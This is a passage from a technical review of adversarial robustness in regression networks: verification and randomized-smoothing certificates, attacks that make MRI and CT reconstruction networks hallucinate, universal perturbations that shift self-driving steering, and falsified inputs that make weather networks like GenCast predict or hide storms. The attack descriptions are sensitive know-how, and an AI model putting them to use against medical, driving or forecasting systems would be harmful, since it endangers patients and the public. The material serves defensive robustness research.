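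One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a single hidden unit, h = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The outputs are 2h and −2h. The solver can find an error above 2 but not above 4. Repeatedly halving the interval from 2 to 4 converges to the exact maximum error of 3, at the input (1, −1), where the output is (4, −4).

This method bounds the distance between f(x) and x for every x in the region, which for an autoencoder is the new-target error. The argument that accurate reconstruction makes an autoencoder robust lacked such a bound. If the network reconstructs every input in the region to within 0.3 per output, moving the input by 0.1 can't move any output by more than 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

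Böing and colleagues tested networks with 35 inputs, 5 hidden units and 35 outputs, which reconstructed short stretches of artificial waves and heartbeat recordings. They compared the largest error found by the solver, set to an accuracy of 0.025, with the largest error among randomly sampled inputs. In 12 regions, sampling underestimated the largest error by 13% to 40%. For one stretch of the wave, sampling gave 0.255 and the solver gave 0.422. The team did not compare the solver with a gradient attack, which would probably have come closer than random sampling.

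The solver doesn't change the network, so the proof doesn't reduce its accuracy. But the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Böing and colleagues write that their method, which uses a general-purpose solver, can't yet handle MNIST, although an MNIST image has only about 22 times as many inputs as one of their signals.

Pal and Johnson (2022) use reachability analysis in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*. They start with the set of all inputs that a fault could produce and compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible output. If the final set stays within the permitted range, no fault of that kind can push the output outside it. They compare the output with the undamaged signal, so their method bounds the original-target error.

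Pal and Johnson's autoencoder has five layers and cleans up sensor signals of 100 time points before a controller uses them. In the one example they report, the fault is a single spike. All 100 outputs were certain to stay within 0.0389 of the true signal. With a tolerance of 0.0233, only 95 were certain to stay within it, and the worst bound was off by 1.55 times the tolerance. Pal and Johnson describe this as work in progress. They did not retrain or alter the network, so its accuracy was unaffected. Böing and colleagues had verified an autoencoder two years earlier, though Pal and Johnson believed their own analysis was the first of its kind.

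### Randomized smoothing for regression

Solvers and layer-by-layer bounds become impractical or very loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems because it treats the network as a black box. It replaces a network f with

g(x) = average of f(x + e),

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every input. In practice a computer estimates g by running f on many noisy copies of x. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the method works even for classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which other certificates could not handle.

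Averaging smooths out sudden changes. For example, the autoencoder that memorised two images 10 apart had a gain of 1,000 near their midpoint. With σ = 0.5, its smoothed output changes gradually from one image to the other, and the gain is at most about 8. But smoothing doesn't help a linear network, because the noise averages out and g is the same as f.

Some versions take the median instead of the average, as *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme outputs. If σ is 0.5 and the perturbation has length at most 0.25, the certificate guarantees that the median under attack lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy outputs. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses median smoothing for networks that score image quality.

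Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify the average for networks with one output. They measure how much f varies under the noise and then work out the worst function that varies by that much. If V is the variance of the noisy outputs, g can't move by more than r as long as the perturbation is shorter than

R = σ · √( ln(1 + r²/V) ).

With σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 10 degrees, R is 0.42 when the standard deviation is 10 degrees and 0.24 when it is 20 degrees.

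Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also measuring the length G of the gradient of g. This separates the steady slope, whose effect is easy to predict, from the remaining variation, which could conceal something worse. The largest possible shift is then

√(V − σ²G²) · √( exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ² ) + R · G.

In the first example, a gradient of 4 degrees per unit raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.49. The gradient's direction isn't needed, which saves a lot of sampling. A known output range, such as −180 to 180 degrees, can tighten the bound further.

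They tested the method on 100 images, using a network that estimates how far an MNIST digit has been rotated and a tolerance of 10 degrees. The table compares it with α-smoothing, an earlier method that leaves out extreme outputs before averaging. The noise level was tuned for each method.

| Certificate | Average certified radius | Certified to at least 0.15 and correct within 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
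| Mean, variance and range | 0.090 | 2% |
| The same, with the gradient | 0.210 | 95% |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 39% |

The smoothed network remained accurate, with an average error of about 4 degrees among the images certified to 0.15. But the certified changes are tiny, since a change of length 0.21 spread over 784 pixels is about 2 of 255 levels per pixel.

Zhang and Frank also measured the gap between their upper bound and an attack. With σ = 0.5, projected gradient descent moved the output beyond the tolerance on 82 of 100 images, using perturbations on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. On the other 18, it found no successful perturbation up to a length of 5, so the gap across all 100 is larger. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from a conservative certificate and how much from the attack missing shorter perturbations that would have worked.

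In two of the 100 cases, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at only 39% of it. These failures come from estimating V and G from random samples, which can give wrong values, and not from the formula itself. Zhang and Frank used 95% confidence intervals in this test, so a few failures are expected. Their intervals also rely on an approximation that holds only for large samples. The certificates are therefore statistical, unlike the proofs for small autoencoders.

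On a network that estimates age from 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the average certified radius was 2.15 for a tolerance of 6 years, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing. The best noise level was 0.75, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which nearly hides the picture. A network that gave almost the same age for every heavily noised face would also have a large certified radius, so these figures mean little without the accuracy of the smoothed predictions.

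According to *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), the main advantage of smoothed regression networks is that the original network does not need to be retrained. The guarantee holds for any network, but a network trained without noise may perform badly on noisy inputs. For classifiers, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that smoothing typically requires training with noise, which takes more computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. Each prediction also requires running the network many times. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies of each photograph in the age test.

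Applying the certificate to an autoencoder would take a separate bound for each pixel. Even if each of 784 pixels can change by at most 0.1, the whole image can change by 2.8 in Euclidean distance. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 39 of the 784 could be wrong, so each would need a much stricter confidence level and a larger sample.

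## Networks that reconstruct images from measurements

An autoencoder receives the very image that it has to reproduce. A network that works for a medical scanner has a harder task, because scanners record images only indirectly. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records spatial frequencies, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. A computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much X-ray radiation passes through the body along many lines. In both cases the measurements are, apart from noise,

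m = Ax,

where x is the image and A is a known matrix. Recovering x from m is an inverse problem.

Scanners usually take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, to save time in MRI and reduce radiation in CT. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) write that a complete MRI scan takes several hours, while patients normally spend a few minutes in the machine. With fewer measurements, many different images fit the data, and the reconstruction method has to choose one. Classical methods pick a simple image, such as one with few edges. Networks learn from examples what real scans look like. Many of them use the U-Net, a design that shrinks the image and then enlarges it, much as an encoder and a decoder do.

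### Why accuracy can force a large gain

Suppose a network f reconstructs two images, x₁ and x₂, with an error of at most δ each. By the triangle inequality,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − f(Ax₁)‖ + ‖f(Ax₁) − f(Ax₂)‖ + ‖f(Ax₂) − x₂‖ ≤ 2δ + ‖f(Ax₁) − f(Ax₂)‖.

The two outputs are therefore at least ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2δ apart, while the two inputs are only ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ apart. Somewhere between them the network must have a gain of at least

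(‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2δ) / ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖.

Let x₁ be a scan of a healthy brain and x₂ the same scan with a small tumour. Suppose the images are 1 apart, their measurements are 0.01 apart, and δ is 0.1. The gain is then at least (1 − 2 × 0.1) / 0.01 = 80. Adding a perturbation of length 0.01 to the healthy patient's measurements can make the tumour appear in the reconstruction, and subtracting it from the sick patient's measurements can make the tumour disappear.

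Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved a bound of this kind in *The troublesome kernel*. The bound becomes large when x₁ − x₂ is close to the kernel of A, the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged.

The proof does not assume that f is a neural network, so it holds for every reconstruction method. A method can keep its gain low only by reconstructing at least one of the two images incorrectly. The table shows this for the brain scans.

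| Largest gain allowed | Smallest possible error on the worse of the two images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 |

Classical methods can avoid the problem because they are designed to recover only some images. For images with few edges and suitable measurements, compressed sensing theory guarantees that the error is at most a constant times the noise. This guarantee is possible only because two such images that differ greatly can't have nearly equal measurements. If the tumour is too faint or too intricate to fit the assumption, the classical method may leave it out.

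For an autoencoder, A is the identity matrix and the bound can't exceed 1, which agrees with the gain of exactly 1 for the best linear autoencoder.

The same reasoning covers the restoration of ordinary photographs. In denoising, as in autoencoding, A is the identity. In enlargement, A averages neighbouring pixels, so its kernel contains fine checkerboard patterns that leave the averages unchanged. In colourisation, the kernel contains the colour changes that leave the grey version unchanged. This fits the tests by Choi and colleagues, in which only the denoising networks resisted attack. It may also explain why training for sharp textures made an enlarging network more vulnerable. A network that produces a blurred average of all plausible details can give the same output when the input changes slightly, but one that has to produce a single sharp texture may switch from one texture to another.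 Tests on a few networks can't confirm this explanation, though.

### Six scanner networks under attack

The bound shows that instability can be unavoidable, but it doesn't show how trained networks behave. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six of them, and the journal PNAS published the study in 2020. Their attack changes the image before the scanner measures it. In the notation used here, the attacker maximises

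½‖f(A(x + η)) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖η‖²,

where p is either the true image or the network's original reconstruction, and λ sets the price of a larger perturbation. Antun and colleagues started from a random η and followed the gradient upwards with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The random start avoids the zero-gradient trap when p is the original reconstruction. The choice of p made a substantial difference to the artefacts they produced in AUTOMAP, one of the MRI networks.

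They also drew card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" on the scans to test whether the networks would keep small details, and they varied the number of measurements.

| Network | Training images | Tiny perturbation | Added symbols or text | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, brains | Noise-like damage that hides details | Kept | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI, hearts | Severe artefacts | Kept | Better images |
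| MRI-VN | MRI, knees | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, medical scans | Severe artefacts, but less unstable than the three above | Not reported | Worse images |
| Ell 50 | CT, ellipses only | Not reported | Lost | Worse images |
| DAGAN | MRI, brains | Not reported | Blurred | Worse images |

For Deep MRI, Antun and colleagues stopped the search early to obtain weaker perturbations. The strongest made the heart almost unrecognisable, and a doctor would reject the scan. The weakest was invisible in the input and produced artefacts that could pass for anatomy, which is arguably worse. In the AUTOMAP test, a heart symbol they had added to a brain scan gradually disappeared as the perturbation grew.

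Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed measurements to a classical method, which favors images that have few edges and are made of a few simple wave-like pieces. Its reconstructions hardly changed, and they concluded that the networks were at fault, not the inverse problem. But they never computed perturbations to attack the classical method directly, so its success shows only that it withstood perturbations designed for the networks.

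The evidence consists mostly of selected pictures and does not include average errors for perturbations of a fixed size. It is enough to prove that these networks have dangerous inputs, but Antun and colleagues acknowledged that such inputs might be rare and called for large statistical tests.

### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

Gottschling and colleagues used the lower bound to explain these failures. Ordinary training rewards accurate reconstruction of the training examples and doesn't penalize a large gain. If the examples include two images whose difference lies close to the kernel, training pushes the network to recover both, which forces the gain to rise. They say such a network lacks kernel awareness. They also link this instability to hallucinations, which are false but realistic-looking details in a reconstruction. SIAM Review published a later version of the paper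 in 2025.

They also argue that failures can occur without an attacker. Buğday and colleagues summarise the results as showing that hallucinations have a probability above zero and that better performance makes them more likely. That probability could still be tiny. In the brain example, the dangerous perturbation has length 0.01 in the direction from the healthy scan towards the tumour scan. If random noise changes each measurement with a standard deviation of σ, its component in that direction also has a standard deviation of σ, however many measurements there are. With σ = 0.01, the noise moves the measurements at least that far towards the tumour scan about 16% of the time. With σ = 0.002, this happens about once in 3.5 million scans.

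For 10,000 measurements and σ = 0.01, the noise vector has a length of about 1, a hundred times that of the adversarial perturbation. A real scanner's noise may therefore be much longer than the attack, whereas the noise used as a control is the same length as the attack.

The trade-off can arise even when no measurements are missing. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyses it for problems that are not underdetermined. In deblurring, for example, the blurred picture can have as many pixels as the sharp one, so the kernel may contain only zero. Blur still weakens fine detail, and a network that restores the detail also amplifies any noise added to it.

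A network that aims for less accuracy can be more stable. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) accepts that networks often fail to give highly accurate solutions with even a little noise, but argues that at high noise levels they can produce solutions that are very robust relative to the noise. This agrees with the table of gains and errors, since allowing a larger error lowers the gain that the bound requires.

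### Tests that also attacked the classical method

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable verdict. They trained more than 25 networks and looked for the perturbation that solves

maximise ‖f(Ax + η) − x‖ subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

Here the attacker changes the measurements by at most a fixed amount in ℓ2 norm. Genzel and colleagues used projected gradient descent with the optimiser Adam and kept the worst result from several random starts.

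They attacked a classical method, total-variation minimisation, in the same way. This method considers the images that fit the measurements to within the noise and chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Its solution has no simple formula to differentiate, so they backpropagated through the steps of the algorithm that computes it. They also gave the method an advantage by tuning it to each noise level.

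The tests covered artificial signals, MNIST digits, images of ellipses and real knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data. In every setting, some networks were at least as robust as total variation. For the ellipses, the networks' errors remained almost invisible with adversarial noise of up to 3% of the measurements' norm in simulated MRI and 1% in simulated CT. On the knee scans, the networks did better than total variation at all noise levels, including zero. Attacks did more damage than random noise, by about the same margin for the networks as for total variation.

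At the largest budgets, ellipses that weren't in the original picture appeared in the networks' reconstructions. Similar ellipses appeared when Genzel and colleagues used total variation to reconstruct the picture from the same perturbed measurements. They infer that the attack had added real features to the measurements. If so, the networks were reconstructing what their input described, and their new-target error was much smaller than their original-target error. Perturbations computed for total variation had no such effect on the networks.

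The networks in the MNIST test were both more accurate and more robust than the classical method. This is consistent with the trade-off, because the measurements were 300 random weighted sums of the 784 pixels, and such sums roughly preserve distances. For a given pair of digits, the distance between the measurements is typically within about 4% of the distance between the images. The lower bound on the gain is then only about 1, so an accurate network doesn't have to be unstable.

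The fastMRI competition follows real scanners in leaving out whole lines of measurements in one direction. Genzel and colleagues found this pattern more vulnerable than their own star-shaped one, even though it kept more of the measurements (23% instead of 17%). With this pattern, both a network and total variation produced false lines. Certain vertical features lie close to the kernel of the sampling pattern, so small changes in the measurements can create them.

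Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four methods on knee scans with about a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, a U-Net and the more advanced VarNet. The third was a classical method that finds an image made of few wavelets, and the fourth was ConvDecoder, an untrained network that they fitted to each scan separately. They computed a perturbation for each method and applied each one to all four.

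Each method reconstructed images less accurately under the perturbations computed for it. Those computed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found for their networks, but those computed for the classical method also had a fairly mild effect on the U-Net. ConvDecoder seemed slightly more robust than the others and VarNet slightly less, but Darestani and colleagues warn against such rankings because the search may have come closer to the worst case for one method than for another. Their averages also come from only ten images.

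Darestani's and Genzel's groups both found networks and classical methods comparable under attack, although the first group describes all the methods as vulnerable and the second describes the networks as resilient. The successful attacks on classical methods are consistent with the stability proofs for those methods. A proof that the error is at most 10 times the noise allows an error of 30% when the noise is 3%, and it applies only to images that meet its assumptions.

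### Where the disagreement comes from

| Study | What the attacker changes | Classical method attacked directly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | The image, with a penalty on size | No | Selected pictures |
| Genzel and colleagues | The measurements, with a fixed budget | Yes | Averages over 30 to 50 images or signals, and selected pictures |
| Darestani and colleagues | The measurements, at stated sizes | Yes | Averages over ten images |

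Most of the disagreement probably arose because researchers did not at first attack the classical method directly. In 2019 they tested it only with perturbations designed for networks, so it looked stable. It lost much of its advantage over the networks once researchers designed perturbations against it.

Robustness also depends on noise in the training data. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the measurements during training, which favours networks with smaller gains, as it does for denoising autoencoders. Without this noise, the error of one MNIST network rose sharply at an adversarial noise level of about 15%. Reconstructing images from the measurements in that test didn't require a large gain, so the instability came from the training. They call training on noiseless data an "inverse crime", a term for testing a method on unrealistically perfect measurements.

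Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the 2019 study had not learned to cope with noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP failed even though, according to Antun and colleagues, its training data included noise. The amount of noise may have been too small, or the design of the network may have mattered more. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that random noise in training does little to protect classifiers, so its success with reconstruction networks shows a difference between the two kinds of network.

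Whether the attacker changes the image or the measurements matters less for MRI than for CT. In the simplest model of MRI, any change in the recorded frequencies can come from an image change of the same length. In CT, the matrix A can greatly shrink some features of the image, so a tiny change in the measurements may correspond to a large change in the image. An attacker limited to small image changes can't produce that change in the measurements, but electrical noise in the detector might.

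Genzel and colleagues also showed that a stable reconstruction doesn't protect a classifier that takes it as input. They trained a network to recognise MNIST digits from reconstructed images, then attacked reconstruction and classification together. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, although the reconstructions they show were still recognisable as a 9. The result was the same whether a network or total variation had produced the image. This is the clearest direct comparison of labels and images as outputs, because the same perturbation that changed the label altered the image only slightly.

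### False details in MRI scans

More recently, researchers have tried to cause damage that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. Buğday and colleagues attacked ready-made U-Net and VarNet models on fastMRI scans and tried to insert a short white line in the middle of the image. Their loss combines the distance from the target image where the line should appear with the amount of change in the rest of the reconstruction. The attack takes 150 small signed gradient steps under an ℓ∞ budget and changes only the real part of each complex-valued measurement.

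To judge how visible the perturbation was, they converted the measurements into images by the simplest method, which fills in the missing frequencies with zeros. The table compares images before and after the attack, both for this simple method and for the networks' reconstructions. A relative error of 1 would mean the change is about as large as the image itself.

| Network and scans | PSNR, simple image | PSNR, reconstruction | Relative error, simple image | Relative error, reconstruction |
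|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knees, one coil | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, knees, several coils | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, brains, several coils | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, knees, several coils | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, brains, several coils | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A coil is one of the scanner's receiving antennas. The networks increased the relative error by a factor of about 10 to 76, but these ratios are inexact because the smaller figures are heavily rounded. VarNet was much more robust than the U-Net on brain scans. It was not clearly more robust on knee scans, where it had a higher PSNR but also a larger relative error.

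The damage often spread far beyond the line. Some knee joints changed shape, and some brains gained folds that don't exist. This is bad for patients, but it also means the attack had less control over the output than its design suggests. Buğday and colleagues take their very low final loss, about 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. But a loss that low fits poorly with a relative error of 0.76, because a short line would change the image much less than that. The raw scanner values are probably so small that even a large error gives a tiny loss.

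(As printed, the algorithm also limits the real part of every measurement to between 0 and 1, which would erase all negative values. If the code does the same, the attack optimised its perturbations on inputs that differ from the original scans by much more than the stated budget.)

Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations, but they report no test with random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues found their own networks very robust to random noise. Buğday's team also didn't attack a classical method, so their study shows that these two networks are fragile but not that the alternatives are safer.

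Buğday and colleagues found that the false details caused by an attack are hard to detect. A hospital has no perfect image for comparison, so they compared each network's output with a total-variation reconstruction of the same measurements. The scores for attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, because the network and total-variation reconstructions already differ so much on clean scans that the extra difference caused by an attack doesn't stand out.

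One possible defence is to train the network on attacks. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, add a second network that generates perturbations during training, while the reconstruction network learns to withstand them. They report better robustness than with other training methods. This defence can remove instability caused by poor training, but the lower bound still applies, so beyond some point more robustness means less accuracy on images that the measurements barely distinguish.

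*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) applies the idea to the choice of measurements. To raise the reconstruction error as much as possible, the attack shifts the path along which the scanner samples frequencies, or swaps a few of the sampled lines for others, rather than changing the recorded values. The network then trains on these bad sampling patterns, which don't simulate a particular malfunction. The training is meant to keep the network from relying on one exact pattern, because real scanners' timing is slightly off and varies between machines.

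## Attacks on driving, depth, forecasting and tabular regression

A network that accurately recovers images from incomplete measurements sometimes must have a large gain. Most regression networks are used for other tasks, such as steering a car, forecasting the weather or estimating a price, and the same argument applies to only some of these tasks. For the rest, the evidence has to come from attacks on particular networks.

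### One perturbation for steering and speed

Zhang and colleagues attacked three networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle and an acceleration. CILRS and CILR learned to drive in the Carla simulator, and MotionTransformer learned from recordings of real roads. Their white-box attack, UniAda, computes one universal perturbation for each video. It may change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 levels in simulated videos and 5 in real ones. In their example, a change of at most 2 levels moved the steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees.

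For each output fᵢ (steering or acceleration) and each frame x, the attacker minimises

(1/β) · exp( −dᵢ · (fᵢ(x+η) − fᵢ(x)) / β ),

where dᵢ is +1 or −1 and sets the direction of the attack, and β is a constant, here 2. The loss falls when the output moves in the chosen direction and rises when it moves the other way. Because it depends on the signed shift and not on its square, it avoids the zero-gradient trap. The exponential gives slightly more weight to frames that haven't moved yet. With angles in radians, a frame whose angle has already moved by 29 degrees still counts 78% as much as it did at the start, so the attack comes close to maximising the plain sum of the shifts.

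The attacker adds up these losses over all frames, with one weight for steering and one for acceleration. Fixed weights can let one output dominate the search, so after each step UniAda raises the weight of the output whose loss has fallen less. On MotionTransformer, switching from equal weights to adaptive ones increased the average speed error from 1.1 to 11.0 km/h and the steering error from 3.1 to 3.5 degrees.

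The table gives averages over seven videos for each network. The ordinary steering error is each network's root mean squared error on its validation data, without an attack.

| Network | Videos | Ordinary steering error | Steering shift, one gradient step | Steering shift, UniAda | Speed shift, UniAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 0.8° | 1.0° | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 0.8° | 0.7° | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
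| MotionTransformer | Real | 2.6° | 1.1° | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

For the two simulator networks, the attack moved the steering angle by more than 30 times the ordinary error. On real roads, the shift was only about a third larger than the ordinary error, although the attack budget was two and a half times as large. At a threshold of 3.5 degrees, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time against CILRS and 33.5% against MotionTransformer. On two of the real videos, both of straight roads, it moved the angle by about 1 degree or less.

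Zhang and colleagues suggest that MotionTransformer held up better because it also receives images of optical flow (the apparent motion between frames), which they left unaltered. In a car that computes the flow from its own camera, the perturbation could affect both inputs. The network also differs from the other two in its design and training data, so the experiment can't show whether real images are harder to attack than simulated ones.

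As with the colourisation network, a single gradient step greatly understated how vulnerable the simulator networks' steering was. Another comparison attack took many steps and computed a separate perturbation for every frame, but moved the steering of CILRS by only 16.6 degrees. In principle, separate perturbations can always do at least as much damage as a universal one, because the attacker could use the universal one on every frame. The comparison attack must therefore have missed better perturbations, and the worst case for individual frames is at least as bad as UniAda's result.

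The attack is "universal" only in a narrow sense, because the study computes the pattern from all the frames of a video (between 15 and 66) and measures the damage on those same frames. An attacker on a real road would have to compute the pattern before seeing the frames. The study also has no noise control, since none of the five comparison attacks is random noise. A shift of 29 degrees from a change of 2 levels is hard to attribute to ordinary noise, but a noise control would make the 3.5-degree shift on real videos easier to judge.

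### From a wrong angle to a wrong path

These tests ran on recorded video, so the car's path never changed. In a moving car, the steering angle affects what the camera sees next, and the network can correct its mistake.

The direction and duration of a steering error matter as much as its size. Suppose a network steers back towards the middle of the lane by 5 degrees for every metre the car is off centre. A perturbation that adds 3.5 degrees to the steering angle in the same direction on every frame pushes the car sideways until the network's correction cancels it, at 0.7 metres off centre. With a 29-degree perturbation, this happens at 5.8 metres, in another lane or off the road. If the errors alternated between left and right, they would largely cancel, even if each one was large.

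UniAda's signed loss is designed to produce errors in the same direction, so it is well suited to such a system. But the example assumes that the shift stays constant as the car moves. A real perturbation may weaken as the view departs from the recorded one, or the unfamiliar view may cause further errors. Only a test in which the network drives can show what happens.

Speed errors can be dangerous sooner, because a later correction is little help to a car that has already entered a junction. In the video of a car stopping for a red light, UniAda raised the acceleration output of CILRS by the equivalent of 26 km/h and shifted its steering by 42 degrees.

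### Depth, motion and position

Some networks use a single photograph to estimate how far away each object is. This is an inverse problem, because a model car nearby and a full-size car further away can look nearly the same. The lower bound on the gain of scanner networks therefore applies here too. Suppose the model car is 2 metres away, the full-size car is 20 metres away, and the difference between their photographs has length 0.1. If the network estimates both distances to within 1 metre, adding that difference to the photograph of the model car raises the estimate by at least 18 − 2 = 16 metres. Somewhere between the two photographs, the network's gain must therefore be at least 16 / 0.1 = 160 metres per unit of change in the image.

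Networks that estimate optical flow from two successive frames face a similar ambiguity. If a blank wall slides sideways, the picture hardly changes, and a network can detect the motion only from faint marks on the wall. An attacker who alters those marks can change the apparent motion. As with scanners, the bound doesn't show how much damage an attack would do to a trained network.

Finding the position of an object in an image is less ambiguous. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that helps choose the radiation dose for CT scans. The network takes scans of a plastic test object containing faint cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how confident a human would be that a cylinder is present, and the coordinates of the cylinder's centre.

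Balli and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack, to change the score's category in up to 75% of cases. Attacks on the position succeeded in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. The two success rates depend on different thresholds, so position may only look more robust than the score. The researchers divided the score into four categories and the position error into three, with limits that depend on the cylinder's size. If a score is near the edge of a category, a tiny shift is enough for the attack to count as a success.

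A second attack searched over many steps for the smallest perturbation that changes the category. It succeeded in only about 50% of cases for both outputs. This is suspicious because the search penalises large perturbations but sets no fixed limit on their size. A good search should therefore succeed nearly every time. The attack used categories derived from the continuous score, and this conversion may have removed useful gradients. Following the gradient of the score itself would have been simpler and probably stronger.

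### Which weather observations an attacker could alter

Weather networks have far more inputs than driving networks. GenCast, a forecasting system from Google, represents the atmosphere with more than 5 million numbers on a global grid, even at a coarse one-degree resolution. It predicts the next atmospheric state from the previous two, then feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. GenCast is a diffusion model, which builds each prediction by gradually removing random noise, so running it several times produces a range of possible forecasts.

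In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) studied who could tamper with these inputs. The numbers on the grid come from data assimilation, which combines observations from land stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites with a short forecast from the previous state. Satellites supply about 90% of the data. A satellite in polar orbit covers the whole Earth roughly every 12 hours, so whoever controls one can influence every part of the grid. Several countries control the nearly one hundred weather satellites that contribute data. An attacker might sabotage a satellite, alter its transmissions or break into a ground station, and an operator might falsify its own data.

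White-box access is a realistic assumption here because the developers of many leading weather networks publish the weights. Black-box attacks would be very slow, since an attacker who can test one perturbation per forecast, every 12 hours, would need about 500 days for 1,000 queries.

### Making GenCast predict storms

To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 40 noise-removal steps of every prediction, which takes too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues approximated each prediction with two steps, one starting from a high noise level and one from a lower level. They drew new noise levels at each of 50 attack steps, so that the perturbation would work for many random draws.

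They chose 100 large cities and a random date in 2022 for each, and altered the grid two days before that date. They tried to push the forecast for wind, temperature or rain beyond a threshold for extreme weather. They limited the noise to 0.25%, measured against the background error, which is the typical difference between a short forecast and the state after assimilation. The table shows the average results.

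| Variable | Noise needed for an extreme forecast | Change in the forecast at 0.25% noise | Attacks a variance test would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | Below 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. When used to hide the European heat wave of 2006, it lowered the forecast temperatures too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would surely question.

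These large effects from small changes fit the argument about many inputs. Two states contain over 10 million numbers, and if the forecast were equally sensitive to all of them, a chosen pattern could move it about 3,000 times as far as random noise of the same size. The feedback adds to the effect, since an error that tripled with each prediction would be 81 times as large after four predictions.

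The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the method lets the attacker change every number on the grid slightly. The 0.25% figure for the size of those changes is also ambiguous. If the perturbation's standard deviation is 0.25% of the background error's, it raises the variance of the noise by 0.0006%, which no test on a few million numbers could detect. If instead the total noise's standard deviation grows by 0.25%, the perturbation's standard deviation is about 7% of the background error's. The second reading fits the detection results better, because the same test detected an earlier attack on temperature 46% of the time, although that attack reached the threshold within the budget on average.

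The low detection rates come from a test that measures only total variance. Imgrund and colleagues made this test stronger than it would be in practice by assuming the defender knows the normal noise exactly. But a perturbation can have normal variance and still form an unnatural pattern, for example if neighbouring points change in ways that real errors don't. The results therefore don't show that the altered data are indistinguishable from natural noise in general.

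The study compares the attack with two earlier, weaker attacks on diffusion models, but not with random noise. Another useful control would be to run the altered grid through a traditional weather model, which simulates the physics. The atmosphere can amplify small disturbances, so even a correct model's forecast should change somewhat when its starting state changes slightly. A rise of 24.6 °C in two days would point to a fault in GenCast only if a physical model didn't produce it too.

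A real attacker would also face obstacles that the experiment leaves out. Imgrund and colleagues changed the grid after assimilation, whereas an attacker would have to choose false satellite readings that still produce the intended pattern after assimilation combines them with data from other sources. New forecasts also replace old ones every few hours, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying readings until somebody acts on a false forecast. The experiment shows that GenCast is highly sensitive to its input grid, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit this with a single satellite.

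### Weather attacks with a target map

Two other groups tried to make a network output a chosen weather map. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked FourCastNet, a network with a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. The attack aimed to make the 24-hour forecast look like the weather 120 hours ahead. With white-box access and no limit on the perturbation, it produced a temperature map closer to this target than to the true weather at 24 hours.

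Without a limit, however, even a perfect network would fail this test. The attacker could replace the starting state with the weather 96 hours later, and a correct 24-hour forecast from that state would match the target exactly. The network would be right for the input it received, so its new-target error would be zero.

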